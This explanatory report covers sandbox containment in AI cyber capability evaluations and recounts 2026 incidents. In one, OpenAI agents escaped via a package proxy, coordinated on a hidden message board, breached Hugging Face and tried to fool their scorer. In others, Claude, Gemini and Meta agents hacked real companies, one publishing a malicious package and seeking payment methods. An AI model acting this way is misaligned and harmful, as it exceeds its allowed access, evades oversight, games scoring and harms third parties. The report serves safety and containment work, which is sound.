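# Containing AI agents that have live network and credential access during cyber capability evaluations

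## What is a cyber capability evaluation, and what can the agent reach?

A cyber capability evaluation is a test of how well an AI model can hack. The evaluator gives the model a security task and tools such as a command line or a browser, then records how far it gets. The model works as an agent, which means it takes many steps on its own. It runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching anything else. During 2026, agents under test at several organisations reached real systems belonging to other people, so evaluators now have to ask what a capable attacker could reach from inside the sandbox.

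### Why developers test hacking ability, and why they switch the filters off

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* explains that a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model could enable someone, or itself, to accomplish. An alignment test instead checks whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend. An obedient model can still be dangerous if it is good enough at breaking into computer systems and a criminal uses it.

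Large developers have tied their release decisions to their models' cyber capabilities. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) reports that every member of the Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, has published a framework that lists advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These frameworks require extra safeguards for models that cross a capability threshold. If a test wrongly places a dangerous model below the threshold, the model won't get the safeguards it needs.

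Evaluation results also go out of date quickly. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends.

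Released models usually run behind cyber classifiers, which block dangerous cyber activity. Evaluators usually switch these off for capability tests because otherwise they could not tell whether a run failed because the model could not do the task or because a classifier stopped it. Developers need to know the difference because they use the tests to decide how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI runs ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, without its production classifiers to estimate the model's "maximal cyber capabilities". According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute can also switch off developers' classifiers, as a trusted testing partner.

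A model tested without classifiers may still show some restraint because of its safety training. The models described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring for misuse but kept that training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack it. Anthropic writes that testing without the release safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", so the sandbox has to prevent harm that the classifiers would otherwise help prevent.

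### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Irregular, a company that supplies tests to several AI developers, uses a random string that nobody could guess and hides it in a file, in memory or elsewhere in the environment. Its tasks range from "strawman" level, which checks that a model can follow simple instructions, to expert level, which is meant to challenge top professionals.

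These tasks are easy to mark because a program looks for the string and no human has to judge the attempt. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on AISI's move away from them, Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) pointed out that a pass-or-fail result makes progress hard to measure. He also said that most of the tasks tested skills only on Linux servers, and hardly any had realistic defensive monitoring. A typical task had a handful of machines on a flat network, where each machine was visible to all the others.

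Flag tasks have also become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 73% of AISI's expert-level flag tasks, which no model could solve before April 2025. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a wider shift from isolated puzzles to realistic environments.

A cyber range is a simulated network built for attack exercises. It may contain several operating systems, firewalls between segments, and false leads. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text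 that a model reads and writes). The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

Other ranges imitate critical national infrastructure, according to AISI's *Inspect Cyber*. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers an open set of ranges with enterprise-like internal networks. Evaluation ranges commonly include realistic details, as Anthropic notes, so a realistic-looking target gives a model no clear sign that it has left the simulation, which complicates containment.

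### One run, from prompt to score

A run is one attempt by one agent at one evaluation task. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can break into the payroll server of a fictional trucking company. The evaluator writes a configuration with two containers (lightweight, isolated environments for running software), one for the agent's workstation and one for the payroll server. A program called the runner starts both containers and copies the flag onto the server.

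The runner then sends the model a prompt with the goal, some details of the environment and instructions for using the tools. The model runs on its developer's servers, outside both containers, and sends back text that includes a command for the runner to execute. The runner executes the command in the workstation container and returns the output to the model, which responds with another command.

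This continues for perhaps two hundred exchanges. The agent surveys the network, finds a login page, follows a wrong idea for forty steps and backtracks. If the flag appears in a command, in its output or in the model's own text, the runner records a success. If the agent runs out of exchanges first, the runner records a failure. In both cases, the runner keeps the transcript and deletes the containers.

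Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation framework, stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* presents this separation as a security measure. An agent can therefore initially reach whatever the container running its commands can reach.

The sandbox's network rules don't apply to tools that run outside it, such as the web search or code execution that some model providers offer on their own servers. In *Isolation Levels*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, advises its users to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access.

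### What a credential is

A credential is a key, token or password that proves identity to a service and carries permissions. The service generally cannot distinguish the rightful owner from anyone else who presents it, so an agent that finds a working credential gains its permissions.

Passwords work until someone changes them, and a second check, such as a code on a phone, can protect them. Programs more often use access keys, which are pairs of long strings. Long-term access keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, do not expire, so a copy that leaks today may still work in three years.

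Temporary role credentials avoid that problem. A role is a set of permissions that isn't tied to a particular person. A trusted program or machine takes on the role and receives credentials that soon expire. The evaluator can attach a role to a rented machine, and AWS supplies and rotates the credentials automatically, so nobody has to write a permanent key into a configuration file.

A cloud machine gets short-lived credentials for its attached role by requesting them from the cloud metadata service. Unless the evaluator restricts access to the service, any program on the machine can request these credentials, including one that an agent has started. Their short lifetimes offer less protection in that case, because the program can request new ones.

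A build pipeline, often called CI for "continuous integration", automatically tests and publishes software when its code changes, and often holds powerful credentials for doing so. For pipelines hosted by outside companies, AWS recommends linking the pipeline to a role, which reduces the need to store long-term keys. A package proxy is an internal service that fetches and stores software packages so that sandboxes don't need to contact public registries.

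### The layers around the agent

The agent starts in the tool container. Most credentials there should be invented for the exercise, like the haulage firm's passwords, and give access only to systems within it. Real credentials can end up there too, such as a token for the package proxy or a key for calling the model. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a platform where the runner makes every call to the model, and the sandbox contains neither the model key nor the address for those calls.

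A container can still reveal information to an agent after credentials are removed. AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and asked it to learn what it could about its surroundings. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified the institute by name and worked out how its internal proxy routed and authenticated calls to models.

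The container runs on a host machine. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything running on the machine. Hardened alternatives put a substitute kernel between the sandboxed code and the host's kernel, or give each sandbox a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

Shared folders are another weak point, because an agent that can write to a folder on the host might change the settings of later runs. Inspect blocks writable host folders by default for this reason, according to AISI's *Sandboxing*. The host also needs its own credentials, for example to fetch container images. An agent that obtained them might interfere with other runs on the machine, and a role attached to the host could give it access to part of the evaluator's cloud account.

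Many sandboxes share internal services. Before July 2026, OpenAI gave each run its own container and let containers install packages through internal mirrors. Some workloads could also read web pages through a cache with central rules, which were stricter for some workloads than for others.

An ordinary credential for a package proxy lets an agent download packages. A credential with write access also lets it leave files where other sandboxes may find them, and an administrator's credential lets it control the whole service. The administrator's credential matters most for containment because the proxy must connect to the internet to fetch packages. The proxy may therefore give the agent an indirect path out, through a permitted internal service instead of a direct connection.

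The evaluator's cloud account holds the rented machines, the stored data and often the secrets of other projects. A credential for this account might let an agent read a single storage folder, or start new machines and create new users, depending on the permissions of its role. METR blocks its standard production sandboxes from reaching the cloud metadata service and the surrounding private network, whatever network access a task specifies.

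An agent on the public internet may find exposed credentials, which are working credentials that their owners have left publicly accessible. An exposed credential gives the agent the same access as the owner's account, and the evaluator cannot restrict or revoke it because the evaluator did not issue it. The evaluator may still be blamed for how the agent uses it. For example, traffic from METR's sandboxes leaves through one shared public address, so an agent's connection looks to an outside company as if it comes from METR.

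### Why allow any network access

The simplest reason to give agents internet access is that they need tools the evaluator did not think to install. AISI opened the internet in one of its range tests partly so that agents could download them.

The agent also has to call the model to get its next step. In METR's design, the runner makes this call from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no connection for it. A product like OpenClaw runs as a complete program inside the sandbox and has to call the model from there. For this reason, AISI kept internal proxies to the models when it initially blocked the outside network.

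Evaluators also want to imitate a real attacker, who can use the whole internet. AISI gives this as a reason for allowing open internet access in its cyber testing. Some evaluations outside hacking also need access, because their tasks involve browsing documentation or working with code repositories. There is disagreement about how much of this access a hacking test needs.

### Four network conditions

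A sandbox is *sealed and holding* when the evaluator has closed the network and the agent cannot get out. By default, a sandbox on METR's platform can reach only the cluster's name-lookup service and the other containers in the same run. Most of Anthropic's cyber evaluations also run in environments without an internet connection.

A test environment is *sealed except for a shared service* when it blocks direct connections but the agent can still reach an internal service. OpenAI described its test environment as highly isolated, with network access limited to installing packages through an internal proxy. Containment then depends on the security of software written to distribute packages, which may never have had to withstand a determined attacker inside the environment.

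In the *believed sealed but open* condition, the evaluator thinks there is no internet access, and may tell the model so, but a working route exists. For example, the configuration that Inspect generates for its standard containers turns networking off, but a custom configuration replaces it entirely, as AISI warns, and the container software allows outbound internet access by default. An evaluator who writes a custom file only to set a memory limit therefore gives the sandbox internet access if they leave out the line that turns networking off.

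A sandbox is *open on purpose* when the evaluator has deliberately granted internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes between two sets of events disclosed in the summer of 2026, one involving a misconfiguration and the other involving deliberately granted access. The scope of deliberate access can vary. For example, METR's users can allow only the few sites a task needs or the whole internet.

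These conditions describe what the network permits, which may differ from what its configuration was meant to permit. A sandbox's condition can also change during a run. For example, if a sandbox is sealed except for a shared package proxy and the agent takes control of that proxy, the sandbox is in practice open. An evaluator who never tests the connections from inside the sandbox has no good way to tell whether it is sealed.

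## What happened when agents got out through a shared internal service?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents got out through the package proxy, which also let agents in separate sandboxes work together. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what the company knew as of 16 July, when it had not yet learned whose agents had attacked it.

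### What the proxy was for

OpenAI ran training and evaluation jobs in the same research environment and controlled each container's network separately from the container itself. The package proxy was a copy of JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI hosted itself. Many jobs logged in to it with one shared credential so that agents could fetch packages.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), whom OpenAI invited to study the incident, point out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate. An agent could therefore see what agents in other sandboxes had been downloading, although OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone. The proxy was on the boundary between individual sandboxes as well as the boundary between the sandboxes and the internet.

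### April to June: first notes, then a way out

As far as OpenAI knows, an agent first wrote an arbitrary file to the proxy on 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't reach. It tried to make the proxy fetch them through server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. The attempt failed, but the agent happened to leave a file behind.

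Four days later, another agent left a file on purpose. It needed a protein database, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note asking for a copy. From 13 May other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they were using the proxy as a message board. They didn't need to exploit a vulnerability, because the shared credential already let them leave files.

On 26 May, agents succeeded in using request forgery to reach the internet through the proxy, partly with information from the board. The same day, agents in an unrelated job reached the internet through OpenAI's web page cache. They found six exposed Hugging Face tokens, used them to create a repository, and set up a relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but the cache was a second permitted service that let agents do much more than its purpose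 required.

An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the agents continued. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym tasks found an authentication flaw in the proxy that let them use the shared credential as an administrator's. They created administrator accounts for themselves, and by 29 June they were running their own code on the proxy.

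On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the proxy to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue, so it did.

OpenAI also writes that the leaders who handled the next incident, on 5 July, did not know about the message board or what the communication between agents meant. Both statements can be true only if the responders' findings of 27 June never reached those leaders. Axios interprets the same report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

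### 4 to 8 July: OpenAI rebuilds the proxy and the agents get out again

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the proxy and it stopped working. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorised account and extensions that let agents run commands. OpenAI took the proxy offline that day and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July it brought up a rebuilt copy, which also happened to erase the message board. It blocked the vulnerable routes it knew of, removed the shared credential from new jobs and reported the authentication flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

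Agents made three early attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt proxy, and all three failed. They reached a public bug-tracking site at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about 47 hours after the proxy came online.

OpenAI had fixed the flaws it had found, but hacking agents in sandboxes could still reach a complicated program with its own internet access, and they found more flaws in it. The blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities.

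The message board also came back, because the rebuilt proxy still accepted some requests from agents that had not logged in, which was enough to let them leave messages. Erasing the old board also didn't change what the agents' model had learned. An internal research model, never intended for release, drove most of the attack, and OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when the first board and the first route to the internet were available. OpenAI later found that training had, in rare cases, reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, and thinks this probably made the model more likely to come up with the idea during the evaluation.

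On 9 July, two agents working separately gained root access (full control) on the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent went out through the proxy instead.

### 9 to 13 July: the intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks. Before attacking it, they gained access to other systems they could work from. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running an application that required no login. The agents took control of the customer's container, which gave them a more flexible internet connection than the proxy did. An agent also found a working credential, in a public archive of pasted text, for an account on a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents used the account to store files, including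 more credentials.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The tokens belonged to ordinary users and gave both read and write access. The agent checked them and posted them on the board, where agents in later runs could use them. Wijk and colleagues mention only two working credentials at this point. Agents also tried to open their own accounts, but Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots. The exposed tokens gave agents access to existing accounts that already worked.

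The agents needed to exploit flaws in Hugging Face's software to reach its production systems, because a user's token does not give access to them. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a file-disclosure flaw, and the server that processed it returned internal files, including a production credential. About eleven and a half hours later, agents used a code-injection flaw to run their own commands on a server that processes datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after the file disclosure worked.

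From there the agents mostly used credentials that they found inside. Less than 13 hours after running code on a single worker, they had administrative and host-level access across several clusters, groups of machines that run software together. OpenAI gives the final extent as follows:

- The agents ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets, and had root access to at least one production machine.
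- They had administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, although OpenAI in one place calls this access read-only. In another cluster they created a privileged container.
- They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data.
- They collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the internal network and the company's messaging system.

Agents also copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. In another case, they encrypted a private benchmark archive and uploaded it in pieces to a public repository.

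On 13 July, the agents used a stolen key to change a private code repository. They opened a draft request to merge the change and triggered the repository's build pipeline, which ran their code and sent a signal to an outside address. The request did not lead to a merge, release or production deployment, but it showed that an agent with a repository credential could start a pipeline without getting anything merged.

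Hugging Face gave a similar but less detailed account of the attack. A malicious dataset caused code to run on a worker, and the attacker then took credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found no tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and found its container images and published packages clean. It was still working out whether the attacker had reached partner or customer data, and it did not mention source code. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's later replay of the attack, reconstructs about 17,600 logged actions between 9 and 13 July.

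Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but the attack had already faded by then. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. The agents had not been discussing any shared deadline, so Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them, though they could not identify it. It is therefore hard to know how far the intrusion would have gone if those agents had kept running.

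### What the agents were after

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, described agents trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) called them "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, but that account is only partly right. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags for their tasks. They were worried about the scoring, because they had read the paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of projects to fool that scorer, and seems to have been mainly a search for information about how it worked.

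OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents could not have improved their scores by any of this. Many of them had tasks that may have had no intended solution, which helps explain why they looked for other ways to succeed.

The agents don't appear to have wanted to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it mapped out what it could do. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, as it would have for any other intruder.

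### How the two companies found out they had the same incident

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. When the company tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own machines. The agents had been running with OpenAI's cyber classifiers turned off, so safety filters hindered only the defenders that week.

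OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents were still active at the time. On 19 July, agents used a recently published operating-system flaw to escape from a container onto its host machine. They gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, some of which belonged to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. In a separate run, agents using a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the proxy's storage and used it to regain administrator access to the proxy.

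An alert about unusual activity under the proxy's cloud roles set off the investigation that day. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the Organization 1 account and told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's proxy and the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation. These matches confirmed OpenAI's part in the attack, and OpenAI went public the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail of the story is that OpenAI learned of its own part by asking for credentials to be revoked.

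In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories on the proxy that agents had used for messages.

OpenAI has since identified four accounts on four outside services that agents entered with exposed credentials during the incident. Agents used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read data from the other two. Agents in other evaluations had entered a few more accounts.

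### What outside investigators could check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, so only a small share took part. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

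The agents were partly organised. They divided up the work, kept mailboxes and had conventions for telling each other to wait. One agent with a large budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

These counts are probably close to the true numbers. The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimate that their records covered a bit over 90% of agents' activity on the board. Agents tampered with some records of their own actions, but only in small tests as far as the researchers could tell.

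The details of who did what, and why, are less certain. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that was also part of the swarm, read most of them. The researchers caught these agents making errors, found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The researchers also could not question the internal research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems.

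OpenAI also set the limits of the work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a review confined to 7 to 13 July. The formal scope went back to 26 June, but almost every transcript the researchers saw was from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier episodes in training, the strength of the safeguards or the later attack on OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they mark in the text. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

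They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. The record from April to June, including the decision of 27 June, therefore relies on OpenAI's own account. The part about Hugging Face is less open to doubt because Hugging Face had its own logs.

A second group, Swarm traces, worked without OpenAI's help. Its *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, draws on traces the agents left in public. It found, among other things, that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and searched the company's internal Slack messages for information about their evaluation.

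### Which barriers held

| Barrier | Did it depend on the proxy? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Block on direct connections to the internet | No | Held on 9 July, even against an agent with root access to the virtual machine |
| Keeping sandboxes off the internet altogether | Yes | Failed on 26 May, and again on 8 July after the rebuild |
| Isolation of one run from another | Yes | Failed in May through ordinary use of the shared credential, and again in July without it |
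| Limits on the package credential | Yes | Failed on 26 June through an authentication flaw |
| Isolation of the sandbox from its virtual machine | No | Failed twice on 9 July |
| Modal's isolation between customers | No | Held, although agents controlled one customer's container |
| Hugging Face's limits on worker credentials | No | Stopped one agent from listing more of the cluster, but other agents found ways around them |

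The block on direct connections worked, and even an agent that fully controlled the virtual machine could not connect to the internet from it. But the proxy was an approved destination with its own internet connection, so the block did not affect requests that the proxy sent for an agent. The proxy also carried messages between runs and accepted the credential that agents turned into administrator access. OpenAI nominally had several barriers, but a flaw in one program could get an agent past most of them.

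Some of the failures were independent of the proxy. The agents broke out into the virtual machine without using it, and the data-processing flaws were Hugging Face's own. If the proxy had been better secured, an agent might still have taken over its virtual machine, but it would have needed another way out. After the incident, OpenAI removed the proxy from this research environment.

The last barrier was the models' own restraint, which stopped only some of the agents. Their instructions were to use only the intended flaw. OpenAI quotes agents that came across the board, recognised the attack as unethical and left. Another agent stopped after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but it carried on when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation.

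## What happened when evaluators thought the network was closed and it was open?

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests for runs in which Claude, its family of models, had reached the internet. It had found three incidents by 24 July, announced them on 30 July, and found a fourth in August. All four happened in test environments built by Irregular, and agents from OpenAI, Meta and Google had also reached real systems from Irregular's environments. The internet connection was open without the evaluators' knowledge, so these agents did not need a software flaw to get out, unlike the agents that took over OpenAI's package proxy.

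In each of Anthropic's cases, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The incidents involved seven runs, each with a single agent working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations in the July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

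### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. Irregular had checked the company's invented name and believed nobody was using it, but the name matched a real domain. The agent's container had direct internet access.

In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the agent attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found the real company. Over the next 150 or so actions, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, read their data and chat histories, found secrets and deleted a user account. The attack ended when the company's server stopped responding.

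Three other runs attacked the same company. Together, the four runs took application and infrastructure credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In every run the agent recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. The agent also found user accounts with capture-the-flag names, which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there.

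### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Claude Mythos 5 also had to hack a fictional company. Early in the run it found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. It also found a document with instructions for the company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry most Python software is installed from. The agent decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. Anthropic thinks this could have been the intended solution but isn't sure.

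The agent spent most of the run getting the package published. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the email providers it tried wanted a phone number. When it could not find a free phone number, it tried to pay for one. It tried credentials for online payment processors, entered a dummy card number on a real checkout page and looked for cryptocurrency. When all of this failed, it searched for email providers again and found a free one that PyPI accepted.

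This run is weak evidence about whether an agent can acquire resources. The agent tried several ways of getting money and none worked, but it spent only a short part of the run on them and described the payment sites as simulated. It also didn't need money, because a free service was enough. An agent that set out to get real money might try harder.

The agent published three versions of the package. PyPI removed it in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had installed it by then. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to enter the vendor's live database. The agent was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

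Soon after choosing its plan, the agent considered that the environment might be real and wrote that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it did not recognise the genuine authorities behind the websites' security certificates and thought the 2026 date on the systems showed they were staged. When the vendors' scanners installed its package, it assumed they were a scripted part of the exercise.

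### The internal research model that stopped

The third incident involved a general-purpose research model that Anthropic uses internally and considers about as capable as Mythos 5. The agent reached its targets through a gateway. Those targets had internet access, so the agent could get online by routing its traffic through them.

Midway through the run, the environment shut down the target machine, which was set to run for only 24 hours. The agent went looking for it and ended up on the public internet. It used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and concluded it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants. It attacked several of them and used basic, well-known techniques to get into one, which belonged to a real company. It downloaded files from that machine and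 installed a remote-control script on it.

Eventually the agent recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic presented this as a hopeful sign that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. Anthropic later replayed the run many times from the moment of recognition, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. The model might have stopped later in some of the others, but it looks lucky that it stopped in the original run.

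### The early Opus 4.6 version that tried to quit

The fourth incident, in January 2026, was the earliest. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally assigned another machine's network address to its target, which made the target unreachable. The agent understood that it could no longer complete the task and used a command to abort it. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluation software. The agent tried to give up seven more times.

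The agent also looked for other ways to its target, and found the same way out to the internet as the internal research model. It got into a third party's machine and found a password there that gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the agent used up its token budget.

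This agent treated the machines it found as part of the exercise, though it never described its surroundings as simulated. Only 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the machines belonged to somebody unrelated. Anthropic is less worried by this incident than by the other three, largely because the agent kept trying to stop. Anthropic has also studied this incident in less depth.

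### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI also had incidents in Irregular's environments, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, attributed them to a misunderstanding with Irregular that left the test systems online while the prompts described the environment as a simulation. In August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during an Irregular test and broken into a third-party service. Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*.

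On 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed three cases in which its model Gemini had got into real companies' systems. All three happened in May, during a capture-the-flag task about a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords to get into a protected system in one case, and used credentials it found in a public repository to get into other systems in the other two. Google told reporters that Gemini stopped each time it identified a company as real, and that the companies suffered no damage (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026). Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini.

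Irregular confirmed to Sabin that Google's cases involved the same security issues as the other developers' cases. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. That fits Google's cases and the Opus 4.7 incident, in which a fictional name matched a real one, but not Anthropic's account of its other incidents, which came from different scenarios. The evaluations in all of these incidents were connected to the internet.

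Nobody has fully explained why the connection was open. Irregular told the Journal that Gemini was not supposed to get online. But a source told Axios that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically do have internet access. If that is right, "misconfiguration" may be too simple a description, since each side may have thought the other had agreed to its version of the test.

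Reports also differ on when Google found out. A Chinese summary of the Journal's story, 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), says Irregular told Google in May. Irregular says it notified all the developers in late July, and an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Google's Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords* (2026), also says Google discovered the hacks in July. July is more likely, because Anthropic says Irregular did not know about the open connection before then.

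Google probably kept quiet about the hacks for about seven weeks. It felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google argued that the model had stopped and so had not been misaligned. It called the episode "mistaken identity", and Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google also compared Gemini to the ethical hackers who find flaws through companies' bug-bounty programmes.

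The comparison is poor because companies that run such programmes invite hackers to test them. Google's main argument also relies heavily on three cases in which Gemini stopped. Anthropic's research model stopped too, but in replays it usually did not stop at that point. Google may have run similar checks on Gemini, but it has not published any. OpenAI's head of alignment, Kai Chen, told the Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it caused no harm and revealed no wider pattern.

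### Operational failure or misalignment?

In its July report, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the evaluation). According to the prompts, there was no internet access, so Claude could reasonably have mistaken real websites for simulated ones. Claude also kept to its assigned task throughout.

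Irregular agrees that the models mistook real systems for simulated ones. It says the real site of the company with the matching name lacked several common security measures, so most frontier models could have broken into it. Irregular therefore thinks the incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. It adds that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

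Irregular is probably right about capabilities, given that several developers' models got in. But the ease of the attack doesn't show whether a model will choose to carry it out, or stop once it knows that the target is real. The low rate is also less reassuring than it looks. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent went outside the exercise after losing its target or failing against it for a very long time. Most runs may never have reached that point, and the rate among those that did could be much higher.

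By September, Anthropic had revised its July view, which had relied on Claude's written reasoning. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis. It found two kinds of misalignment, which it calls "biased reasoning" (a model's habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and "recklessness" (a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It still holds that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed.

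### Rerunning the models with altered evidence

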